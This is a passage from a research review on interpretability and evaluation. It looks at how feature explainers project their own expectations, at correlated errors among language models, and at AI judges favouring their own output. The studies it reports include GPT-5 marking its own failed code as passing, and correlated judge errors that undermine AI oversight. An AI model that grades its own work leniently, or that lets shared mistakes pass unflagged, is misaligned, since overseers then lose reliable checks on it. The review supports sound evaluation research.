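The team also ran the reverse test, training the verbalizer on fictional people and giving it activations from a subject that had not been trained on them. A verbalizer that reported only what the subject had learned should have scored zero. The actual scores ranged from 12% for countries to 45% for foods. The 12% is close to what guessing would give, and the verbalizer had barely learned the countries, getting only 14% of them right when asked directly. Guessing is less likely to explain the 45%, unless a few foods were much more common than the rest.

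Small answer sets caused a clearer problem for Patchscopes, an older method that inserts an activation into an untrained copy of the model. Patchscopes usually inserts the activation at each layer in turn and gets credit if any of the answers is correct. On the shuffled profiles, it correctly named 24% of favorite sports and 27% of board games. Li and colleagues then let a model that saw no activations answer the same number of times, and it got 19% right in each category, so most of Patchscopes' apparent success was probably luck.

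Their main result held for a second model, Ministral 8B, whose verbalizer named 100% of countries on the stereotyped profiles, 1% on the shuffled ones and none on the fictional ones. They also tried tasks other than answering questions. When they asked for short descriptions of people, a verbalizer that had not learned the shuffled profiles was right 1% to 3% of the time, whether or not the subject had learned them. When both the verbalizer and the subject had learned them, the verbalizer was right 19% to 35% of the time.

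In another task, the subject was given someone's details followed by the words "Their name is". A verbalizer trained on the stereotyped profiles recovered part of the name from a subject trained on the shuffled ones in up to 14% of cases at the later layers, but never the full name. The activation probably contained the first name, since the subject was about to output it. The verbalizer therefore seems to have reported something that its own training would not have suggested.

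### Larger verbalizers with more varied training

Karvonen and colleagues had more success of this kind. They rebuilt the shuffled profiles with 100 people and tested verbalizers based on open models of up to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with their full training mixture, and a verbalizer based on Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. They too suspect that the subjects did not encode the facts robustly. The subjects answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

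Their strongest evidence comes from 20 versions of Gemma, each trained by other researchers to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever stating it. The verbalizer had not been trained on these models, and the prompts did not contain the word. It still named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading it from a model's internals. The verbalizer could not have guessed the right word that often from its own training alone, so some of the answers must have come from the activations.

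A verbalizer can evidently read some of what a subject encodes and fill in the rest from its own prior. Karvonen and colleagues point out that their training does not teach a verbalizer to express uncertainty, so it often answers even when its confidence is low. This makes projection hard to spot, because an answer based on the verbalizer's prior looks like one based on the subject's activations.

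None of these experiments measures how often projection affects labels written from example texts. An explainer that works from passages typically sees dozens for each feature, far more evidence than a verbalizer gets from one sentence containing a name. A person can also read those passages to see what evidence the explainer had. A comparable test would be to train a subject model on an unfamiliar grouping with a known definition, find the feature for that grouping, and check whether explainers describe it as the nearest familiar concept instead.

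### Agents that may already know the answer

An explainer can also be strongly predisposed to describe a particular component in a certain way because its training data included research on that component. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) evaluates an agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, that runs experiments on a subject's components and describes what each one does. Most of these components were attention heads, which move information between words. The team gave the agent six tasks that human researchers had already analyzed and used GPT-5 to compare its descriptions with theirs. The agent seemed competitive with the experts.

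One of the tasks, among the best-known examples in the field, is completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. The team asked Claude what it knew about the task without letting it run any experiments, and Claude listed the attention heads involved, by layer and number, with their published roles. During the analysis, Claude had given no sign of recognizing the task, and most of its descriptions did not use the original paper's terms. For a different task, tracking which object is in which box, Claude didn't recall the published findings but guessed something similar.

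GPT-5 could also recall findings about the sentence-completion task. So the explainer, the judge and the reference answers in this evaluation all drew on the same publication, and a mistake in it could have affected all three.

To test whether the agent relied on memory alone, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with scrambled versions of the same results. Accuracy hardly changed while scrambled data made up less than about 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply. If Claude had simply been reciting the paper, scrambling the results should not have affected its accuracy. The stable accuracy below 70% is ambiguous, because Claude may have filled the gaps from memory or may still have detected the original pattern through the noise.

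The agent also departed from published descriptions when its results did not support them. Earlier researchers had described one attention head in the small model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous word, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this. The team checked 150 other texts and found that the head attended most to the previous word in only 42% of cases. The agent seems to have relied here on its results rather than on whatever it expected.

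Few autoencoder features are famous enough for an explainer to have read about them, so direct recall probably affects a small share of labels. The guess about objects in boxes is more relevant to labeling at scale. An explainer that can guess a plausible answer from the task alone may get credit for a discovery when that guess matches the published answer. If the subject does something less expected, the same guess would project the explainer's own expectations onto it.

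### Vague labels as a rival explanation

Many labels that look like projections may just be too short. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) reanalyzed 722 features that human experts had labeled in two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82% of features shared their label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", covered 101 features across 18 layers. The average label was about three words long.

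McCann measures the loss in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates. If N is the number of features and n is the number that share a given label, the average uncertainty left after reading a feature's label is

remaining uncertainty = Σ (n/N) · log₂ n

with one term in the sum for each label. Picking out one of 722 features takes about 9.5 bits. The labels supply 6.65 bits on average and leave 2.85, which is like having to choose among seven features.

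The people who wrote these labels did not share the subject model's training the way another language model does, so something else must explain the overlap in their labels. Their notes suggest they often knew more than the labels convey. For example, notes on features labeled "plural nouns" mention algebra, scientific text and several languages. Of the 70 features with notes, 39 had notes containing qualifying words such as "mostly" or "except".

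A label that is only vague should produce false alarms, while a projected label can also miss real activations. "Plural nouns" is true of a feature that responds only to plural nouns in algebra, but it also covers many texts where the feature is inactive. "Delays in public transport" leaves out the overdue library book, which activates the lateness feature. McCann proposes a test that should expose vagueness. A judge sees a label along with texts that activate the labeled feature but not a similar one, and texts that do the opposite. If the label fits both features equally well, the judge will do no better than chance.

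The count of shared labels probably overstates how common vagueness is. The annotated features come from a study of how models carry out particular tasks, and the most common labels mostly concern singular and plural forms, so many of the features were already similar. Some may be near-duplicates that should share a label. McCann expects machine-written labels to overlap at least as much but did not measure this. Grindrod lists 25 machine-written labels for randomly chosen Gemma features, ranging from roofing materials to aviation regulations. All 25 are different, but a sample that small from tens of thousands of features would contain few repeats anyway.

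The need to keep labels short can also cause both vagueness and projection. Familiar concepts tend to have short names, while unfamiliar ones take a sentence or more to explain. An explainer limited to short labels will therefore favor familiar concepts, even if it has detected that they don't quite fit. If so, allowing longer labels would remove some projections, even with the same explainer. It would not help where the right concept was never among the explainer's candidates.

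### New words for what models represent

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that better descriptions in existing words won't be enough. They assume that people and models divide up the world differently, and they want new words for the concepts that don't match. Their example is the "sentiment neuron", which OpenAI found in 2017 and whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and his coauthors would give its concept a new name, such as "sentiment-M" for the machine's version, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. A familiar name encourages researchers to stop looking for those differences.

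One objection is that models will come to share human concepts as they improve. Hewitt and colleagues reply that models with superhuman abilities are likely to have more unfamiliar concepts, and they point to chess, where researchers extracted new concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. Another objection is that a long enough description in ordinary words could convey such concepts. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible but think the descriptions would be too cumbersome to use and combine.

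One method adds a new word to a model's vocabulary and trains only the numbers that represent it. Suppose the training prompts use the new word to ask for a certain kind of answer, and the answers are always one sentence long. The word then comes to mean something like "one-sentence" to the model, without anyone defining it.

The follow-up offers some support for the second objection. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught a small Gemma model new words for seven kinds of answer, including short, flattering and wrong ones. They asked the model to describe each word in English, then put the description into the prompt in place of the word. On average, the new words produced 92% of the intended change and long descriptions in ordinary English produced 83%. The model's first synonym produced only 25%, so longer descriptions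 recovered most of what a single synonym lost. But people already have names for all seven kinds of answer, so the comparison can't show how well ordinary English would work for a concept that has no name.

When asked for synonyms of its new word for one-sentence answers, Gemma included "lack". Hewitt and colleagues then asked it for "a lack answer", and its average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. They tried the same request on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never learned the new word, and its median response fell from 37 sentences to 4. They call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that works as a synonym for models but strikes people as unrelated. Both models come from Google, and similar training may explain why they respond alike, though the team did not establish the cause.

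Such a word could mislead a human reader if used as a label. If Gemma labeled a feature "lack" and Gemini scored the label by using it to predict the subject's behavior, the label might pass because both models connect the word with brevity. But a person reading it would look for something missing.

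## Which mistakes language models share

A shared blind spot is a mistake or missing distinction common to the explainer and the subject. It can produce a label that looks ordinary to a person, whereas a label like "lack" would at least look odd. A person could catch the misattributed Einstein quotations by checking a good reference book, but it is harder to notice when both models confuse a concept with a cue that usually accompanies it.

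Sound medical claims, for example, often come with percentages, a sample size and the name of a journal. A subject model might therefore have a feature that is active on any health claim written in that style. It would be active on an invented trial in which 412 adults took a useless supplement, and inactive on a plain remark that smoking ruins your lungs. An explainer that also treats the style as a sign of good evidence would label the feature "well-supported medical claims". As with the Einstein label, a scorer that makes the same mistake would correctly predict the feature's activity on both passages, so the label would pass. Anyone who then used the feature to select reliable advice would include the invented trial. An accurate label would be "health claims in the style of a research report".

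Nobody has measured how often shared mistakes affect feature labels. The available figures come from quizzes and judging tasks, where researchers can compare models' answers with a key.

### How often models choose the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analyzed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong option. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if models chose randomly among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

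They also estimated which characteristics go with more agreement. On Helm, sharing a company added about 2 percentage points. Accuracy mattered much more there: two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 14 points more often than two average models. On Hugging Face, the same gain in accuracy added about 5 points, sharing a company about 7, and sharing a base architecture about 8.

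Random choice is a weak baseline, because people who write multiple-choice tests try to make the wrong options tempting. In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 189 models and 31,554 questions, and predicted models' answers better when they estimated each option's appeal than when they recorded only right or wrong. An option's appeal may not even depend on the question. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) gave GPT-4o nine reading questions without their passages, 1,200 times each, with the options in random order. On three of them, it chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. When he also removed the questions and asked it to pick from the answers alone, its choices were still very uneven.

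The agreement can be even higher in a narrower field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

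Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they gave the same answer, and the groups reflected the models' ability more than which company made them. This is weak evidence about shared mistakes, because strong models will always agree often, even if their errors are unrelated. For example, two such models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on at least 81% of questions.

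### Similarity after allowing for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure they call CAPA:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that two models pick the same option if each draws its answer from its own probabilities. For a question with options o, that is the sum of p₁(o) · p₂(o), which they average over all questions. Expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. If a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and each question has m options, then

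expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (m − 1)

A similarity of zero means that the models agree no more than their accuracy implies. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, with full confidence in every answer. Their expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65. If both are right on 72% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on another 8%, their observed agreement is 0.80 and their similarity is 0.42. If both are still right on 72% but they never give the same wrong answer, their similarity falls to 0.19.

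Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes on both large question sets the study used. This worsens the problem for labeling, since researchers usually choose the strongest explainer and scorer they can afford.

### Nine judges worth about two votes

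Judging tasks are closer to a scorer's work than quizzes are. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 sentence pairs came with labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct.

To express the result as a number of votes, let φ be the average correlation between the errors of k judges. If each judge's error has variance σ², the average of all their errors has variance σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. An average of n independent judges would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

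n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli measured a correlation of φ = 0.391 between the judges' errors, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise this above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas a simulation with independent errors predicted about 94% for the panel. When all nine judges gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

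The effective number describes how precise an average is. It does not mean that two judges could replace the panel. The same pattern appears outside this task. In the judging study by Hossain and colleagues, three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right on 91–93% of 400 pairs of responses, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independence predicts. By the formula above, the three were worth 1.4 independent votes. The ratio of 7.7 is high partly because the judges were so accurate. With the same error correlation of 0.56, judges that were wrong 35% of the time would err together only about twice as often as independence predicts.

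Judges can share errors even when their designs differ. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text, alongside three ordinary language models. On the cases where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its error. If the errors had been independent, about 50% would have.

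Some reported correlations between models' errors are close to meaningless. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three companies' models on 568 yes-or-no questions and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, with error defined as the forecast minus the outcome. But by that definition, two forecasters who answered 50% every time would have an error correlation of 1, because their errors would vary only with the outcomes, which are the same for both.

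### Errors in the activations

Labels describe a model's internals, so it matters whether models share errors there as well as in their answers. Two models could reach the same wrong answer in different ways. Gorbett and colleagues tested for both kinds of shared error in 15 open models that judged whether claims were true. They compared each model's yes-or-no answers with those of a linear probe trained on the model's final-layer activations to tell true claims from false ones.

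The probes' errors had an average correlation of 0.28, against 0.25 for the outputs, a difference within the margin of error. With a second type of probe, the difference was larger, at 0.12. Two probes accepted the same false claim 9.1% of the time, compared with 13.3% for two outputs, but almost all of the improvement came from the probes being more accurate. To check whether the probes made similar errors because they had learned from the same examples, the team trained the two probes in each pair on separate examples. This lowered the correlation by about 0.04 for the second type and made no real difference for the first.

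Reading activations therefore doesn't avoid shared errors. But people train a probe to find a concept they have chosen, while an autoencoder finds features without a concept chosen in advance. The result makes it plausible that models have the same faulty groupings inside them, but it doesn't show that any particular feature is a faulty grouping. Gorbett and colleagues also point out that the probes may have responded to how familiar a claim sounds, which would be a spurious cue like the one in the medical example.

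### Is shared pretraining the cause?

Models could make the same errors even if they had learned from entirely separate text. The possible causes predict different patterns:

| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Shared pretraining text | Models repeat errors that are common and consistent in that text, even on questions people find easy. Models with different training text share fewer errors. |
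| Hard or ambiguous questions | People fail on the same questions, and the correlation disappears among questions of equal difficulty. |
| Wrong answer keys | The most accurate models "err" together the most, and correcting the key removes the errors. |
| Shared habits in reading the task | Errors lean in one direction, and clearer instructions reduce them. |
| Shared post-training data | Models share more errors after fine-tuning than before it. |
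| Copying between models | A few pairs are nearly identical, even in their unusual errors. |

Some questions are hard for every model because the models lack the information needed to answer them. Among the hardest questions in the Colombian law test, several referred to a document that the models never saw, and one concerned a ruling issued after their training. But difficulty for people explains little of the correlation that Kohli found. Dividing the sentence pairs into three levels by how much the annotators disagreed accounted for 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted if the judges' errors were independent. Using ten levels accounted for 13.5%. Even on pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

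*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Ali looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together, beyond what each model's skill and each question's difficulty would predict. Across 24 models and 500 questions, the strongest pattern came from answer letters. One small Llama model chose "A" 81% of the time, and when Ali moved the options around, the pattern followed the letter instead of the question. When he counted only questions that a model got right in all four arrangements, he found a borderline excess beyond that prediction, which disappeared when he kept only one model from each group of closely related models.

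These results are compatible, because Ali estimated difficulty from the models' own answers, while Kohli took it from people. In Ali's estimate, a question that every model gets wrong because of the same misconception counts as difficult. Together, the two studies suggest that some questions are much harder for language models in general than for people. Shared training text would have that effect, but so could anything else the models have in common. Ali's test also does not account for which wrong answer a model chose, and it would often miss a weaker pattern.

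Models can appear to share a mistake when the answer key is wrong. Bradley examined seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same wrong answer. In six, the official answer was mistaken or more than one option was correct. He considers such questions exceptional, but they matter more as models improve. If judges with independent errors were wrong on 3% of cases, and 5% of the answer keys were wrong, each judge would appear to be right about 92% of the time, and their errors would appear to have a correlation of 0.59. That is very close to what Hossain and colleagues measured for their three strongest judges.

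They checked for noise by randomly reversing up to 10% of the labels, and the correlation barely changed. But they ran this check on the panel of smaller models, which were right only about 63% of the time, so a few more wrong labels couldn't have made much difference. Better evidence comes from a second dataset, about safety, where the three strong judges were right only 71% of the time and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. Wrong labels would have to be extremely common to explain that, although people may disagree with the judges about what is safe. Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.36 between probes on carefully checked factual statements, where wrong labels should be rare.

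**Habits in reading the task.** Kohli's judges called too many sentence pairs contradictions. This mistake accounted for about half of the wrong answers on the pairs that all nine judges got wrong, although annotators labeled only 16.5% of all pairs as contradictions. The judges in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* mostly gave lower ratings than people did, perhaps because the people followed conventions that the instructions left out. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026), models guessed the coefficients in statistical regressions, and different models' errors had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. This was partly because the models estimated how each variable relates to the outcome on its own, when the task called for its effect with the other variables held fixed.

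Such habits are a nuisance on a quiz, where better instructions can remove them, but they can themselves be the shared error in a label. If the explainer and the scorer both apply the word "contradiction" more broadly than people do, a label containing it may pass every test and still mislead readers.

Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and similar mistakes was stronger in models fine-tuned to follow instructions, which is consistent with an effect of shared post-training data. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on preferences between responses and found that the correlation fell slightly, by 0.02, but their fine-tuning was brief and used only about 200 examples.

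Copying probably explains some pairs of models with nearly identical mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the test. The two models have no publicly stated connection. But such pairs are too rare to produce the overall pattern. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers and still found that mistakes became more alike as accuracy rose, though this comparison does not rule out a company training on a rival's output.

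The best evidence for how pretraining leads models to share mistakes comes from *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), which trained small models on artificial problems with a mixture of right and wrong answers. When the wrong answers were random, the models gave the correct answer 59% of the probability. When the wrong answers all followed one rule, that fell to about 48%, so the models no longer favored the correct answer. Models trained on the same web text should therefore pick up its consistent misconceptions more readily than its scattered mistakes.

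*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) may show this happening with concepts. It asked four companies' models about 300 writing systems and found that they attributed certain properties too often or too rarely, in almost the same directions and amounts. The paper traces these errors to the written record that all the models learn from. Bradley's comparison gives a weaker hint. DeepSeek-Coder-V2, which its developers had tuned on computer code, shared unusually few errors with the other models, but so did one version of Llama 3, whose close relatives did not.

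None of these studies varied the pretraining text while keeping everything else the same. Companies also differ in their methods and model sizes, and Goel and colleagues note that to establish causation, researchers would need a way to make a model less similar without making it less capable. The amount of shared training also doesn't reliably predict the size of the correlation. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same Qwen model, changing only the random seed. The two judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, lower than for the three strong judges from competing companies. Shared pretraining is probably one cause of the correlated errors, but the measured correlations don't show how large its effect is.

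### How far quiz results apply to labels

The results apply best to scorers. Deciding whether a passage fits a label is much like deciding whether one sentence contradicts another, so correlations between about 0.2 and 0.6 are a reasonable guess for scorers too. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) studied an even closer task, sorting political texts into categories, and found that models with similar training tended to misclassify the same documents. RoBERTa, an older type of model that the researchers trained on labeled examples, seemed to take its category boundaries more from those examples and less from prior expectations. A scorer of that kind might catch some errors that another language model would miss.

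Explainers write their own answers instead of choosing among four options, which leaves far more room to disagree, and *DECODE* found that they often do. They can also use the passages in front of them to correct their expectations, while models usually answer quizzes from memory. For both reasons, two explainers should give the same wrong label less often than two models choose the same wrong quiz option.

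The quiz results are more relevant to shared blind spots, because passages cannot correct a misconception that the subject shares. But the high correlations between leading models may not apply to much labeling work, which uses a large explainer and a small subject. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. If the same holds for the misconceptions behind features, a leading model should share few blind spots with a small model it labels, and more with a model as capable as itself.

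### Labels in other languages and scripts

Karne (2026) tested labels directly in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*. A feature labeled "Olympic athletes" should be active on a sentence about an Olympic athlete however someone writes it. Serbian allows an unusually clean test because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one into the other without changing a word.

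Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, along with reworded versions that native speakers had checked. He ran them through Google's Gemma-3-27B and selected features that were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version of it. Neuronpedia supplied labels by Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash Lite, and he kept the features whose labels described content instead of language or style. He then counted how often a feature was inactive on another version of the same sentence. These are the results for the features with Claude's labels:

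| Version of the sentence | Inactive at layer 16 | Inactive at layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian, original wording | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 34.6% |

The order matches how common each form probably is in training text. English accounts for 40–45% of web pages, Russian for 6–7% and Serbian for less than 0.3%, and an older estimate put Serbian use at about 70% Latin and 30% Cyrillic. The comparison between languages is somewhat unfair, because Karne chose features that were already active on English and Russian. That choice doesn't affect the comparison between the two Serbian alphabets, where the meaning and wording are identical. An inactive feature also doesn't prove that the model missed the content, since a more general feature may have been active instead.

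Karne suggests that the features are at fault, because the results were nearly the same with Gemini's labels. This conclusion is right about the inconsistency itself, but the agreement between explainers adds little evidence for it. A feature's label does not affect whether the feature is active on a sentence. The labels only determined which features entered the test, and Karne got much the same results without that filter. Two explainers would therefore have produced similar figures even if one had written much better labels.

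The labels did not mention the limitation, although a manual check found most of them accurate for the passages on which their features were most active. If those passages included little or no Serbian, they could not have shown any explainer that the feature often fails on it. An explainer might also label a feature for Olympic athletes as if it worked in every language, leaving out the exception even when the passages show it. Karne did not vary the passages, so his study cannot distinguish between these explanations. He proposes drawing passages from several languages.

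The subject's weakness with Cyrillic Serbian may well come from its training text, and the explainer's training text probably contained little of it too. But the models share this weakness only if the explainer or scorer also has trouble recognizing an Olympic athlete in Cyrillic. A scorer that reads Serbian well would predict activity where there is none, which would lower the label's score if the test included Serbian passages.

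## What self-preference and self-recognition show

When the explainer and the scorer are the same model, it may score its own labels too generously. Some labeling studies use one model for both roles, including *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* and part of the study by Gur-Arieh and colleagues. The evidence about this risk comes from model judges that grade summaries, code and medical answers. None of it concerns feature labels, so applying it to them takes some care.

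### Preferring a text and recognizing it

Self-preference means that a judge rates its own output higher than its quality warrants, relative to other models' output. Self-recognition is the ability to tell one's own output from text by others. Suppose a judge sees two labels for the lateness feature: "delays in public transport", which it wrote, and "things past their due time", which another model wrote. The judge would show self-preference without self-recognition if it preferred the transport label because that is how it would put things, but couldn't tell which label it wrote. It might also identify its own label correctly and still rate the other one higher.

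Research on the link between self-preference and self-recognition starts with Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They took 1,000 news articles with human-written summaries from each of two collections, and had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarize the articles too. They then showed each model an article with two summaries, its own and one by a person or another model. They asked which summary was better to measure self-preference, and which one the model had written to measure self-recognition, and recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer. They asked every question twice, with the summaries in opposite orders, because the order affected the models' answers. Swapping the summaries reversed Llama 2's preference 89% of the time, GPT-3.5's 58% and GPT-4's 25%.

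GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time, while Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from human ones. The models also favored their own summaries. If two fair judges agree about quality, their preferences for their own summaries should add up to 100%, such as 60% for one and 40% for the other. For every pair of models, the total was more than 100%.

The team then used 500 articles to train GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, and both reached over 90% accuracy. The better a model became at recognizing its summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear.

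Panickssery and colleagues call this initial evidence, but not proof, that recognition causes preference. They checked that training had not simply improved the models' summaries, which would have justified a stronger preference for them. They also trained models on unrelated questions, such as which summary was longer or had more vowels, and found the same relation between recognition and preference. This fits their hypothesis, but it could also arise because the recognition and preference questions used the same pair of summaries and the same two answers, "1" and "2". A model that has learned to output the number of its own summary may keep doing so when asked which summary is better.

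In another test, the researchers labeled the summaries with the names of the models that wrote them, sometimes swapping the names. On one of the two collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred the summary labeled with their own name even when the other model had written it. The swap made no clear difference on the other collection, or for Llama 2 on either. A stated author can therefore sway a judge, but this doesn't show that judges identify the author without a label.

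### When a judge's own answer really is better

None of these measurements controlled for quality, as Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge. If a model's answers are better than a rival's 80% of the time, a fair judge should choose them 80% of the time, even when the judge is the model itself.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, correct for this by subtracting an outside estimate of quality:

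self-preference = judge's win rate for its own answers − win rate according to gold judgments

The gold judgments combine the verdicts of three other models, and they matched people's choices in 74 of 100 comparisons. Using them as a baseline can reverse a conclusion about bias. Qwen2.5 72B slightly underrated its own answers against those of Llama 3.1 70B, giving them a win rate of 52.3% when the gold win rate was 54.5%. Comparing only the two models' verdicts would have suggested that Qwen favored itself, because Llama gave Qwen's answers a win rate of 50.0%. Other judges did overrate themselves. In one comparison, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has had only pretraining, gave its own answers a win rate 25.6 points above the gold win rate.

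The bias seemed worst in small models, but guessing could explain this. Gold judgments correct for the quality of the answers, not the accuracy of the judge. When comparing its own answers with those of Llama 3.1 70B, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters overrated its own by 41.7 points, and one with 14 billion by only 2.1. A judge that guesses at random gives itself a win rate of 50%. If the smaller model's answers deserved to win about 8% of the time, guessing alone would make it look biased by 42 points.

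The same problem affects strong judges on hard questions. A judge usually gives a wrong answer because it can't solve the question, and then it may also be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one. It will often choose its own wrong answer, but it might choose a wrong answer from another source just as often.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing control. They took cases in which the judge's answer was worse than a rival's, according to an answer key or to other models. They measured how likely the judge was to vote for its own answer, then replaced that answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the rival's, and measured again:

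excess = P(vote for own inferior answer) − P(vote for another model's inferior answer)

On Chen and colleagues' data, the half-billion-parameter Qwen model preferred its own inferior answers with 49.8% probability, and its excess self-preference was −0.2 points, so it was probably guessing. Across 37,448 comparisons with 16 models, only 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured remained, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance.

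Some large excesses remained, mostly in bigger models. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Llama 3.3 70B favored its own wrong answers 23.3 points more than other models' wrong answers, and Qwen2.5 72B did so by 19.3 points. On the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used, however, the excess was negative. GPT-4 favored its own inferior summaries 18 points less than other models' inferior ones on one collection and 23 points less on the other. This result seriously weakens the original finding of self-preference but does not refute it. The GPT-4 figures come from only 59 and 104 cases, GPT-5's ratings determined which summaries were inferior, and two summaries can both be worse than a third without being equally bad.

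This control removes cases that matter for labels. A judge may vote for another model's wrong answer because the judge has the same misconception. This isn't self-preference, since the judge would accept the answer from any source, but a scorer lets a correlated labeling error through in the same way. The low figure of 10.4% is therefore not evidence that shared errors are rare.

### Cases where a computer can check the answer

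In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked 12 models whether pieces of code would pass particular tests. They avoided disputes about quality this way, because running the code shows whether it passes. GPT-5 wrongly marked tests as passed in 38% of cases where its own code had failed them, compared with 1.9% of cases where code by unrelated models had failed.

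That gap is partly because strong models' bugs are harder to spot. But even on tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, GPT-5 was still over five times as likely to miss its own failure. Most other judges were only 1 to 2 times as likely to miss their own failures as unrelated models' failures. When the judges checked whether models had followed simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, only two of the 12 showed a statistically clear bias.

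GPT-5 may be repeating an error here rather than favoring itself. A model that misreads a problem while writing code may well misread it again while checking the code, and so accept the bug as correct. Similarly, a model that misses a distinction when it writes a label may miss it again when it scores that label.

### Why measures of self-preference disagree

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, used pairs of answers that seemed equally good. Two strong models scored every answer out of ten, and the team kept pairs whose scores differed by at most 0.25. They counted how often a judge chose its own answer in both presentation orders. As a baseline, they subtracted how often the same judge chose a given answer in both orders when other models had written both answers.

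LongCat-Flash-Chat, from Meituan, chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in only 19%, compared with a baseline of 42%. Of the 20 models, eight favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three showed almost no bias. Seven of the 20 were poor at telling clearly good answers from clearly bad ones, so their preferences mean little. Of the other 13, six favored their own answers, four favored other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. The answers in each pair may be less evenly matched than their scores suggest, because the two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice the gap the team allowed within a pair.

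*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports self-preference in every judge tested. Eight recent models each answered 620 questions that doctors had asked during their work. Each model then scored and ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written which. On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the mean rank the other seven judges gave those answers.

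The team also used two other measures, which often pointed elsewhere. These are the results for half of the judges:

| Judge | Places higher than other judges ranked its answers | Points above other judges' scores (0–5 scale) | Share of rival answers it ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|---|
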